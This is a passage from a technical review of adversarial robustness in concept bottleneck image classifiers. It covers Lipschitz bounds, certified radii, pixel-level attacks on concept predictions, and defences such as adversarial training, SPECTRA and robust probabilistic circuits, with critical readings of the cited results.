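The earlier model has a single concept, a logit of 6, and L = 8 for the logit. At that image, the score changes at a rate of at most 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 per unit of pixel distance. Dividing the score's distance to 0.5 by 0.02, as if that were the Lipschitz constant, gives a radius of 25. But if the logit falls at its full rate, the label changes at a distance of 0.75, because the sigmoid's slope rises a hundredfold on the way to the boundary. A measurement at the starting image misses this increase.

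### Local constants, and why attention needs them

A valid local constant must bound the score's rate of change at every point within some distance R of the image. In the one-concept example, the logit stays above 1.84 within a distance of 0.52, so the score changes at a rate of at most 0.95 there. The score is 0.498 from the boundary, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.498/0.95, or about 0.52. The global constant of 2 guarantees a radius of only 0.25.

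In a deep network, computing a local upper bound on the Lipschitz constant starts with the range of values that each neuron can reach within distance R of the image. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive over that range and slope 0 if its input stays negative. Only the remaining ReLUs can switch slope. A smaller R leaves fewer of these and gives a tighter bound, but each image needs its own calculation.

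The difference between global and local Lipschitz constants matters more for vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. Its attention layers multiply the tokens by learned matrices, then replace each token with a weighted average of all the results. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that sum to 1.

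*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and measures lower values on attention scores from three sizes of vision transformer. Attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to bound because its dot products multiply the input by itself.

Suppose a self-attention layer takes two tokens, each a single number, a and b, and every learned matrix is 1. The new first token is the average of a and b, with weights proportional to e^(a·a) and e^(a·b). With a = 0 and b = 20, the weights are equal and the result is 10. Raising a to 0.01 shifts the weights to about 0.45 and 0.55 and the result to about 11, a change about 100 times as large as the change in a. At a = 0, the result changes with a at a rate of 1/2 + b²/4. This rate grows without limit as b grows, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

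Sridhar's assumption that h has a finite L holds for his ResNet-18. For a bottleneck on a vision transformer, the tokens must be bounded as well as the weights. They are bounded for valid images because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the network is continuous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves a finite bound for attention that depends on the norms of its inputs. A vision transformer therefore has a finite constant on the set of valid images, which is all the proofs about ρ/L require.

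Computing a useful value is another matter. Luo and colleagues give an upper bound for one attention layer when the tokens lie within a distance R of zero. If R and all the relevant matrix norms are 1, it is

√(3 × (4n + 1 + n)),

where n is the number of tokens. A transformer that cuts a 224 by 224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 tokens plus one that collects the result, which gives a bound of about 54. Twelve such layers multiply to more than 10²⁰, even before counting the residual connections. Such a bound certifies nothing in practice.

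Layer normalisation, which transformers also use, rescales each token to a standard spread, so its gain can become very large when a token's entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues describe replacements for both layer normalisation and dot-product attention, such as computing attention scores from squared distances. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

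### Building a network with a known constant

A defender who trains h from scratch can control L during training. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the network's parameters, or the optimiser. The usual target is a weight matrix W whose singular values are all 1, which means W is orthogonal if it is square. Such a matrix preserves lengths, so a stack of them loses little to misaligned directions.

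The first method adds a penalty

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, the norm sums the squared entries, and β sets the strength. With suitable step sizes, one step on this penalty changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. The classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere at the same time, so they end up only close to orthogonal. If the spectral norm of each of 20 layers is 1.05, the product is 2.7. The defender still has to bound the constant after training.

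The second method builds the constraint into the layer. The optimiser changes a free matrix θ, and the network uses a function of θ whose spectral norm is never above 1. One such function is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix it is a rotation, and training learns the angle. Convolutions are harder, and several methods handle them by transforming the image into frequencies and back in every layer. The network also has to evaluate the function and differentiate through it at every training step.

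The third method starts with orthogonal weights and changes the update rule to keep them orthogonal. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then moves along the curved set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line. Hu and colleagues use this method for their LipNeXt networks. Because each update is small, they replace the matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, with the first few terms of its series. Once per pass through the data, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues shift some of the channels by one position instead of using convolutions, after proving that a length-preserving convolution within a single channel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

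The activation function also affects which functions a network with a small Lipschitz constant can represent. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) shows that a ReLU network whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. The usual construction feeds x and −x into two ReLUs and adds the results. Both of its weight matrices have norm √2, and scaling those norms down to 1 gives |x|/2. The paper proposes an activation that sorts small groups of values instead, which preserves the vector's length. LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

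Proofs about L assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but in practice its arithmetic is rounded. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to a formally verified certifier's certificates when the network ran with ordinary rounding. An adversary who controlled the weights could produce false certificates for ordinary test images. To fix this, Murray keeps the exact-arithmetic constant and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs.

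### Margins, small details and the price in accuracy

Rescaling a classifier's scores can set L = 1 without moving the decision boundary, so L = 1 alone does not make the classifier robust. Training must also keep images far from the boundary, so Lipschitz networks use a margin loss. Certifying a Euclidean radius ε requires the correct class's score to exceed every other score by more than √2·L·ε. The simplest loss penalises any shortfall from this margin. With L = 1, the required margin is 0.2 for a radius of 36/255, a standard test value, and 1.41 for a radius of 1.

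In a concept bottleneck model, the corresponding requirement is that ρ exceed L·ε. The concept loss partly helps meet this requirement by pulling the scores of different species towards different label vectors. However, the concept loss can also conflict with a small L. Suppose the concept "black eye" depends on 20 pixels, or 60 values, and a different eye colour changes each value by 0.5. The two images are then 0.5 × √60 = 3.9 apart, so a score that moves from 0 to 1 between them requires L of at least 0.26. With L = 0.038, the strictest target, the score could move by only 0.15. The network could then hardly distinguish the two eye colours, although it could still respond to a large black wing.

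The same tension appears in the accuracy of ordinary classifiers with L = 1. In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the following certified accuracies for their largest LipNeXt networks, which set new records at these radii. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
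|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 (0.14) | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks of two billion parameters each, trained for different radii. Training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. A standard ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet correctly. The smaller radius is also tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, it changes each color value by about a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

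The CIFAR networks also needed extra training images from an image generator, because without them certified accuracy began to fall as the networks grew. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. CUB has only about 60 photographs per species, and any generated images would need concept labels too. Training an h with a small L on CUB alone would probably reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

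### A penalty on random noise

Khalid and Paaßen tried a much cheaper method that limits sensitivity only near the training images. For each training image x, they add Gaussian noise to get a neighbour y, and they add to the loss

max(0, ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² − L × ‖x − y‖²),

with L = 1 and a weight of 10. Here h stands for their embedding network, which is a small convolutional network with no concept labels. The squares make no difference to the condition at L = 1, but at any other value the penalty would enforce √L instead of L. Their nearest-prototype classifier resembles the linear g that picks the species with the nearest vector of voted labels, so the experiment is close to a test of a Lipschitz-trained bottleneck.

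Khalid and Paaßen compared four models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The models had either a prototype classifier or an ordinary linear one, and were trained with or without the penalty. All had similar accuracy on unaltered images, about 98% on MNIST and 70% on the other two datasets. Under attack, the prototype classifier with the penalty consistently did best, often by more than a standard deviation. On MNIST, it failed only when the attack altered the digits so much that a person might not recognise them. On the other two datasets, it still failed on images that a person would label correctly, and Khalid and Paaßen call its robustness there unsatisfactory.

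The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. An attack with many small steps can follow a curved boundary that a single step misses, so these results may overstate the models' robustness. Khalid and Paaßen also did not bound L after training, so their theorem gives no certificate for the trained models.

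The penalty can allow large constants because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. Suppose the embedding responds to only one direction in a CIFAR-10 image, with slope s. Noise over the image's 3,072 values has only about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of its length along that direction. A network with s = 20 would break the condition on fewer than 1% of the noise samples, so the penalty would seldom apply even though L is 20 times the intended value. Adversarial training searches for the worst direction, which takes more computation per step.

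### No bottleneck model has a known constant

No published concept bottleneck model appears to have a measured or enforced L for its input-to-concept map. Sridhar recommends lowering L through the architecture or regularisation but does neither. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* computes an exact constant, but only for the part of the network that follows the concepts. Zhang and colleagues, who tested bottlenecks with an image generator, certify some predictions by adding Gaussian noise to the generator's internal variables. The resulting radius applies in the generator's space and does not cover arbitrary changes to pixels.

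Existing methods could fill the gap in at least two ways. One is to build a post-hoc bottleneck on a frozen network with L = 1. Its concept scores are a fixed matrix times the embedding, so L for h is at most that matrix's largest singular value, which is easy to compute. This value is larger when concepts overlap. For concept vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they are all perpendicular and almost 10 if there are 100 nearly identical ones. The designer would have to accept the frozen network's lower accuracy.

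The other is randomised smoothing, which Zeng and colleagues used on an encoder's output, but with the noise added to the pixels instead. It doesn't require the original network's Lipschitz constant, so it also suits vision transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise in the input gives a new function with a known Lipschitz bound. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a smoothed concept score changes at a rate of at most 0.4/σ. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a pixel perturbation of length at least 1.28σ, which is 0.64 for σ = 0.5. The guarantee again holds only at a chosen confidence level, and h must still be able to recognise a curved beak in noisy images.

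## Attacks on concepts through the pixels, and training against them

No published bottleneck model comes with a usable value of L, so most evidence on how much the pixels must change to alter a concept comes from attacks. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of such attacks. Sinha and colleagues searched for small pixel perturbations that changed a model's predicted concepts but not its predicted label. After such an attack, a radiologist checking the concepts behind a correct arthritis grade might see a severe bone spur reported that the patient doesn't have. Sinha and colleagues warn that this error could lead to expensive drugs or even surgery.

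### Erasing and adding concepts while the label stays the same

Sinha and colleagues used CUB, the knee x-rays (which have ten graded concepts) and ConceptMNIST, which they made by giving each MNIST digit 12 concepts. Ten of these indicate which digit it is, and two indicate whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. The researchers drew 500 random test images from each dataset and skipped any that the model mislabelled or whose concepts it predicted badly.

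An erasure attack lowers the score of one present concept below 0.5. An introduction attack raises the scores of absent concepts above 0.5, and a confounding attack does both at once. All three follow the gradient of a weighted sum of two terms, one that moves the chosen concept scores and one that supports the original label. Each step changes every pixel value by 0.0001. The search stops when the label changes, the steps run out, or the largest change to any pixel value reaches a fixed limit.

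For the bird photographs, that limit was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51/255, more than six times the common limit of 8/255. On an image of 299 by 299 pixels, it allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 104. A perturbation that long could lower a score from 0.9 to 0.5 even if L were only 0.004, so a successful attack at this limit does not show that h is unusually sensitive.

An attacker can often erase a concept without changing the label because many changes to the concept scores don't affect which label g outputs. In the crow and raven example, black plumage has a weight of 2 for both species. Lowering the black plumage score from 0.9 to 0.4 takes 1.0 off both totals, so the model still outputs "crow" even though it no longer predicts black plumage.

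The table shows how often erasure succeeded. Hybrid training, Sinha and colleagues' own scheme, trains h alone on the concepts for half of the epochs, then trains h and g together at a lower learning rate.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |

Each success is a separate image that hides one concept, so 66% is not the share of concepts hidden in a single image. For the x-rays, a success means the concept's value changed by more than 2. Without the concept term, Sinha and colleagues' search erased at most 4% of concepts on any dataset.

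Introduction attacks on CUB added false concepts equal to 30% to 33% of the number originally present and kept at least 92% of the original ones. On the digits, the added concepts reached 114% of the original number for the joint model. A digit has only two or three concepts, and most of the absent ones name other digits, so the model must often have predicted concepts such as "is a 3" and "is a 7" together for the altered images.

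Confounding did the most damage to the model's explanations. On CUB, the altered images kept only 31% of the joint model's original concepts and gained another 13%.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training produces the most vulnerable concepts. In joint training the label loss also changes h, so a concept score can depend on any image feature that helps predict the label. If a species usually appears against water, the score for one of its concepts may rise with blue pixels in the background, so an attacker could also raise the score by changing the background.

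The evidence for this ranking is mixed. The ranking holds for erasure on all three datasets, although on CUB the gap between joint and sequential training is 10 percentage points, with standard deviations of 7 and 4 over three training runs. For introduction on CUB, the three schemes give nearly the same results. Under the confounding attack on x-rays, sequential training did worst, with an average concept change of 1.06, compared with 0.57 for joint training.

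The weight on the concept loss, λ, may also explain part of the gap. Sinha and colleagues set it to 0.001 for their joint bird model, a tenth of the value Koh and colleagues used for the results given earlier. This joint model got 13% of the bird concepts wrong, while Sinha and colleagues' sequential model got 7% wrong. A joint model with a larger λ might have resisted the attacks better.

### Changing the label while the concepts stay the same

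Opsahl and Antun's algorithm has the opposite goal of changing the predicted class while keeping every concept on its original side of the 0.5 threshold. It modifies projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes the input in small steps.

Before each step, the algorithm finds the concepts whose logits lie between −0.1 and 0.1 (scores between 0.475 and 0.525). It then checks whether the planned change to each pixel value would push any of these scores towards the threshold. If so, it reverses the change and shrinks it to a tenth of its size. If a concept flips anyway, the attempt fails.

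Opsahl and Antun compared the algorithm with ordinary PGD on CUB and on synthetic images of two simple shapes. In the synthetic data, the pair of shapes determines the class, and the concepts are properties such as stripes or outline colour. The success rates count only images whose class changed while no concept did:

| Data | Number of concepts | Modified attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
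| CUB | 112 | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Synthetic, 10 classes | 5 | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Synthetic, 21 classes | 9 | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The attack works because g adds up many small changes. Suppose 100 concepts each have a weight difference of 0.5 between two species. Shifting every score by 0.04 in the harmful direction removes a lead of 2, and only scores within 0.04 of the threshold could cross it. With five such concepts, the same shift would remove a lead of only 0.1.

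When g receives logits, even a single concept's logit can change a lot, for example from 6 to 3, and still clearly indicate that the concept is present.

The pixel changes on CUB were probably small. Opsahl and Antun set the size limit to 1, which does not restrict pixel values between 0 and 1. But their best step size for CUB was 0.000075, and they allowed 300 steps while tuning the attack. If the final runs also used 300 steps, no value changed by more than 0.0225, or about 6 on the 0–255 scale. On the synthetic images, 800 steps of 0.001 allowed changes of up to 0.8, so those perturbations may have been plainly visible.

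A better-trained bird model might resist this attack more often. On about half of the test images, 15 or more of the 112 concepts were wrong. Opsahl and Antun describe this as about as good as random guessing, because few concepts are present in any image. A g that works with such scores must rely on differences that have little to do with the named concepts. On the synthetic data, the models learned the concepts properly and the attack still succeeded on 27% to 36% of images, though ordinary PGD did nearly as well.

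The reported rates are probably too low for the models that Opsahl and Antun attacked, because their algorithm gives up as soon as one concept flips. They suggest letting it backtrack instead.

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 before g receives them prevents this attack if the model has no side channel. If no concept flips, g receives the same input and returns the same label. Opsahl and Antun trained such a model on CUB but did not attack it, and it was substantially less accurate than the soft model. An attacker could also still change its label by flipping a concept.

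### Why pixels unrelated to a concept can move its score

An attacker can change a wing score without altering the wing. In a 2021 study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues computed saliency maps for single concepts, which show how strongly each pixel affects an output. According to Sinha and Zhang, the maps highlighted both the part of the image showing the concept and irrelevant content such as background noise.

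The simplest saliency map is one row of the Jacobian J, arranged as a picture. Researchers often criticise such maps as explanations, because the effect of tiny pixel changes may be a poor guide to what would happen if the wing were missing. But that effect is what matters to an attacker, so a map that highlights the background shows that background pixels can change the concept prediction.

Masking tests the effect of a large change. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities*, by Raman and colleagues, uses it to examine whether a concept prediction depends on the region where the concept appears. Sinha and Zhang report that bottleneck models still gave values for a concept after the whole region containing it was covered. Similarly, Saralajew and colleagues found that blurring a body part barely lowered the scores of its concepts. The models must infer the concept from something else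 in the picture.

A limit on the change per pixel value makes weak dependence on many pixels especially dangerous. Suppose the logit for "black eye" changes at a rate of 0.1 for each of the 60 values that show the eye, and at a rate of only 0.001 for each of the other 268,143 values in the image. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.02 gets

- 60 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.12 from the eye
- 268,143 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 5.36 from everything else.

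Together, these changes lower the logit from 2.2 to about −3.3 and the score from 0.90 to 0.04. Nearly all of the effect comes from pixels that each matter a hundredth as much as a pixel of the eye. A saliency map of this model would still look reassuring, because it would show a bright eye on a faint background.

Bottlenecks that take their concept scores from a vision-language model have a similar weakness. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows that CLIP often predicts concepts that are absent from an image or misses ones that are present, which the paper calls concept hallucination. The paper proposes a method that disentangles the image embedding to localise concepts. If a model already predicts a false concept on an unaltered photograph, an attacker who wants that concept in the explanation doesn't need to change the image.

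### Training h on harmful images

Sinha and colleagues' defence, robust concept learning, is a form of adversarial training aimed at the concepts. It alternates between two steps. The inner step starts from a training image x with true concepts c and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the concept predictions worse:

x̃ ← x̃ + step size × sign of the gradient of the concept loss at x̃,

while keeping every pixel value within the permitted distance of x. The outer step then updates the network's weights to reduce

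label loss + λ × concept loss + α × loss on the altered image x̃.

The paper's text defines the last term as the concept loss, but its pseudocode uses the label loss, so it is unclear which loss the experiments used. Sinha and colleagues combined the defence with both joint and hybrid training.

The eye example shows why adversarial training should help. When a logit is linear in the pixels, the worst perturbation within a limit ε shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 6 for the eye values and 268 for the others, so training on the worst perturbation penalises the weak background weights far more in total than the strong weights on the eye. This encourages the network to base the concept on the pixels that show it.

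On CUB, the defence reduced erasure substantially but also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts | Concepts erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 66% |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 59% |
| Joint with the defence | 27% | 19% | 32% |
| Hybrid with the defence | 28% | 18% | 23% |

Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of the standard and defended models as similar. This description is fair for the digits, but on the birds the defence added 7 or 8 percentage points to the species error. The defended models also made more concept mistakes than any undefended model.

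On the knee x-rays, erasure fell from 54–62% to 1–5%. The defence also reduced confounding on CUB, where the hybrid model kept 61% of its original concepts, compared with 31% for the undefended joint model.

The results for introduction on CUB are harder to interpret because the paper gives 23% for the defended hybrid model in one table and 7% in another. The 7% may be a copying error, since it appears with a retention rate of 61%, the same pair of numbers as for confounding. But that table also gives 12% and 14% at larger pixel limits, and a well-run attack should not do worse when the limit is larger, so the 23% is also doubtful.

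These results would be more convincing if Sinha and colleagues had also tried attacks adapted to the defence. They reran their original attacks with larger limits, which is a useful but weak test. On CUB, erasure against the defended model rose from 23% at a limit of 0.2 to 31% at 0.4 and 36% at 0.5, while erasure against the undefended joint model rose from 65% to 99% at both larger limits.

A limit of 0.5 on the change to each pixel value lets an attacker turn any photograph plain grey, because values range from 0 to 1 and none is more than 0.5 from the midpoint. This erases every concept that the model does not report for plain grey. The attack still failed on 64% of concepts, so either the requirement to keep the label unchanged ruled out most of the images that would have succeeded, or the search did not find them.

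The paper describes erasure as using at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001 each, which means no pixel value can move by more than 0.1. Raising the limit above 0.2 should then have made no difference, so the runs with larger limits probably used other settings.

A stronger test would check for gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients near an image too small or misleading to guide an attack, although adversarial images still exist nearby. A saturated sigmoid can cause this because it is nearly flat. To get around this, an attack could follow the gradients of the logits instead of the scores, start from many random points, or use a method that needs no gradients.

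The x-ray results most need such a test. The confounding attack changed concepts by an average of 0.57 in the joint model, but by only 0.002 to 0.006 in the defended models. Concept predictions on unaltered x-rays were also slightly better with the defence than without it. The defence may work that well on these images, but gradient masking would produce the same numbers.

### Perturbing the image and the internal representation together

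Robust concept learning perturbs only the pixels, so it trains h to be less sensitive but does little to move images away from g's decision boundary. A defence that also perturbs the concept representation could in principle both lower L and raise ρ.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a model this way in *Stabilizing Intrinsic Explanations*. They start from the model in *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023), which represents each concept by a vector called a slot and computes the slots by attention over the image's features. As in concept embedding models, each concept carries more information than a single score, so the label guarantee based on concept scores does not apply.

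During training, one module perturbs the image, another perturbs the internal representation, and an added loss term penalises high curvature, meaning a slope that changes quickly. Park and colleagues expect lower curvature to give a smaller local Lipschitz constant, but it does not guarantee one. For example, the function 100x has no curvature and a Lipschitz constant of 100.

They tested the CUB model with PGD and with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks used to detect gradient masking. The table shows the percentage of labels that stayed correct. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit on pixel changes is about a quarter of one display step and the largest is about two and a half steps.

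| Largest change per value | PGD, original model | PGD, defended model | AutoAttack, original model | AutoAttack, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 71.1% | 74.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.003 | 27.5% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.005 | 9.3% | 13.5% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The defence brings small gains at every limit except the largest under AutoAttack. At a limit of 0.01, a twentieth of the one Sinha and colleagues used on the same dataset, neither model classified any birds correctly under AutoAttack.

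Robust concept learning reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs, but this training raised it from 90.3% to 91.3%. With only a tenth of the training images, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.3%. The perturbations therefore seem more useful for learning from few images than as a defence.

One reason may be that Park and colleagues perturb the model only during the first 10% of training, a schedule they chose because it gave the best accuracy on unaltered images. Extending the perturbations to 25% of training lowered accuracy to 72.1%. The chosen schedule need not be the best one for robustness, and the remaining 90% of training can undo some of the early gains.

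These figures also count only labels. *Interpretable but Fragile*, which compares bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers, measures concept flips and label flips separately. Both measures are necessary because, as the attacks of Sinha and colleagues and of Opsahl and Antun show, concepts can change without the label changing, and vice versa.

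## Defences placed after the concept layer

Adversarial training changes h so that the concept scores move less when an attacker changes the pixels. Two other defences work on g, which turns the concepts into a label. Sridhar's SPECTRA trains g to keep its decision boundary far from the concept scores. A robust neural probabilistic circuit replaces g with a rule that can still give the right label when a few concepts are wrong.

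### A reward for distance from the boundary

SPECTRA, short for Semantic Perturbation-based Concept Training for Robustness against Attacks, adds one term to the training loss:

−λ_s × log(1 + ρ²).

Here ρ is the concept radius that Sridhar's closed-form attack computes, and λ_s sets the strength of the term. A larger ρ lowers the loss, so training tends to increase ρ.

Sridhar trained the ResNet-18 bird model, with its 312 concepts and 15 species, for 50 epochs at each of several values of λ_s:

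| λ_s | Accuracy | Reported ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 37 million |

The paper's abstract reports that ρ rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline, but no model in the table achieved both. The model with a ρ of 4,249 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. The small loss comes from λ_s = 0.083, the setting Sridhar recommends, where accuracy fell by 2.0 points and the reported ρ was 14.30.

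Even the 2-point loss is uncertain. CUB's usual split has about 29 test photographs per species, or 435 for 15 species, so an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance differences between training runs may be larger. At λ_s = 0.004, accuracy was 5 points higher than without the added term, even though that term is only about −0.001.

ρ measures how far the concept scores must move, not how much computation the attacker needs. The closed-form attack takes the same amount of computation whether ρ is 0.46 or 4,249. This contradicts Sridhar's claim that the jump at 0.083 is a phase transition that makes attacks computationally infeasible.

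### Distances that the concept scores do not allow

The last five values of ρ are too large to be average distances to the nearest label boundary, so something other than robustness must have raised them. With 312 scores between 0 and 1, that average is at most about 8.8, and no single distance can exceed 17.7.

The most likely cause is the pseudoinverse, which Sridhar's algorithm uses by default. It can overstate the radius because it makes all the classes tie. In the two-concept example, w_A − w_B is (3, 4). If we add a class C that trails B by 3, with w_B − w_C = (3.04, 3.97), the line where A ties with B is almost parallel to the line where B ties with C, so they cross far away. The pseudoinverse returns the change (−16.2, 11.7), which has length 20, although the label still changes at a distance of 0.4.

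Because of this error, training could raise the computed ρ for every photograph at once by making the weights of two species almost equal, or several weight differences almost parallel. This need not move any label boundary further from the photographs' scores.

The form of the reward would explain why ρ then grows so large. Once ρ is large, each further doubling lowers the loss by about 1.4 × λ_s. A true radius of at most 17.7 would limit log(1 + ρ²) to 5.7. If the training images had the reported ρ of 49 million, the reward at λ_s = 0.3 would lower the loss by 10.6. A model that guesses blindly among 15 species has a label loss of only 2.7, so inflating ρ could lower the total loss more than learning to classify the birds.

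Another possible cause is that the formula also gives misclassified images a positive radius. If g puts the annotated concepts of an A image 0.4 inside B's region, the term may push them further in. That could produce 14.30 but not 4,249, provided the code takes the smallest distance over all wrong species. A model that is right on 61.6% of photographs from 15 about equally common species must get some photographs right for at least 10 of those species. For photographs of those 10 species, the smallest distance is at most 17.7, whichever sign the margin has. The reported ρ behaves like a harmonic mean, which a few huge values hardly raise, so it could then reach at most about 27.

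Both explanations are inferences from the formulas and the table. Anyone with the trained weights could check them by computing the exact concept radius of each photograph. The first four values of ρ are at least possible. The four-fold increase at λ_s = 0.079, with a loss of 1.5 points of accuracy, would be a useful result if the formula did not inflate the increase too.

### SPECTRA does not train h to resist pixel changes

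The ρ in the loss comes from the dataset's annotated concepts and the weights of g. Neither depends on h, so the ρ term has no gradient with respect to the weights of h and does not control L.

SPECTRA can still affect h indirectly, because the label loss reaches h through g. If the weights of g shrink, h can keep the label loss low only by making the concept scores differ more between species. That might raise L and cancel the gain in ρ.

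The loss also measures ρ at the annotated concepts, but at test time g receives the scores that h outputs, which can lie much closer to a boundary.

The paper's pixel-level evidence consists of two example photographs. A PGD attack with a limit of 0.1, confined to the tail of a black-footed albatross, made the undefended model predict a least auklet. Noise with a limit of 0.4 on the breast of a sooty albatross made the same model predict a Laysan albatross. The SPECTRA model's prediction did not change in either case.

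Two photographs are too few to estimate a success rate. If Sridhar computed the PGD perturbation against the undefended model, it was also not the worst perturbation for the defended one. Noise is an even weaker test. A fair test would attack the defended model's label on every test photograph, at several perturbation sizes. Each successful attack would also give a lower bound on L.

### A circuit that tolerates wrong attributes

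Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, replace yes-or-no concepts with attributes that take one of several values, such as colour or shape. For each attribute, h outputs probabilities that sum to 1. In place of a linear g, the model has a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how often each combination of attribute values occurs with each class. The circuit gives P(y | a), the probability of class y given a combination a. The model's score for y is then

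P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(y | a),

where the sum runs over all combinations a. To get P(a | x), the model multiplies the separate attribute probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is known. There is no side channel, since the score depends on the image only through the outputs of h.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs, which they labelled by colour, shape, symbol and text. It classified 99.9% correctly, as did an ordinary network. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 82.3% for a standard concept bottleneck model and 93.4% for an ordinary network.

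An attacker can exploit the combinations that never occur in the training data. If a perturbation makes h predict a white no-entry sign, most of the weight moves to a combination for which the circuit has learned nothing reliable. Weixin Chen and Han Zhao keep h and the circuit but combine them differently in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (September 2025).

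They list the combinations that are common enough in the training data and assign each to its most probable class. The distance between two combinations is the number of attributes on which they differ, and d_min is the smallest distance between listed combinations of different classes. From this they compute a radius

r = ⌊(d_min − 1)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The neighbourhood of a class contains its listed combinations and every unlisted combination within distance r of one of them. Different classes are at least 2r + 1 apart, so no combination falls into two neighbourhoods. Error-correcting codes repair up to r wrong symbols in a message by the same rule.

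The robust circuit adds up the probability of each neighbourhood and multiplies it by the circuit's prediction for the listed combinations of that class. A combination with up to r wrong attributes therefore counts as correct.

### A road sign with one wrong attribute

Suppose a model has to distinguish only two signs:

| Sign | Colour | Shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | Red | Circle | Slash |
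| Priority road | White | Diamond | None |

The signs differ in three attributes, so d_min is 3 and r is 1. Suppose h gives probability 0.95 to each of red, circle and slash on a clean photograph of a no-entry sign. The no-entry neighbourhood contains every combination with at least two of these three attributes correct, and its total probability is 0.993.

An attacker now changes the pixels so that the probability of red falls to 0.02 and the probability of white rises to 0.98, without affecting the other attributes. The correct combination then has a probability of only 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.018, while the combination of white, circle and slash, which no real sign has, has a probability of 0.884.

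The original circuit's answer then depends mostly on the probabilities it gives the entries for that combination. If none of these exceeds 0.3, no entry can score above 0.38 overall, even if every other combination favours it. The model outputs "priority road".

In the robust version, the combination of white, circle and slash belongs to the no-entry neighbourhood because only the colour is wrong. The neighbourhood's total probability is still 0.904, so the model outputs "no entry". In general, if an attacker alters at most r attributes, the neighbourhood's probability cannot fall below the product of the probabilities that h still gives to the correct values of the unaltered attributes. Here that product is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

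If the attacker also switches circle to diamond with probability 0.98, most of the weight moves to the combination of white, diamond and slash. This is one attribute away from the priority-road sign and two from no entry, so the robust circuit counts it as a priority road. The probability of the no-entry neighbourhood falls to 0.04. When two attributes are wrong, the rule makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

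### Accuracy and attack results

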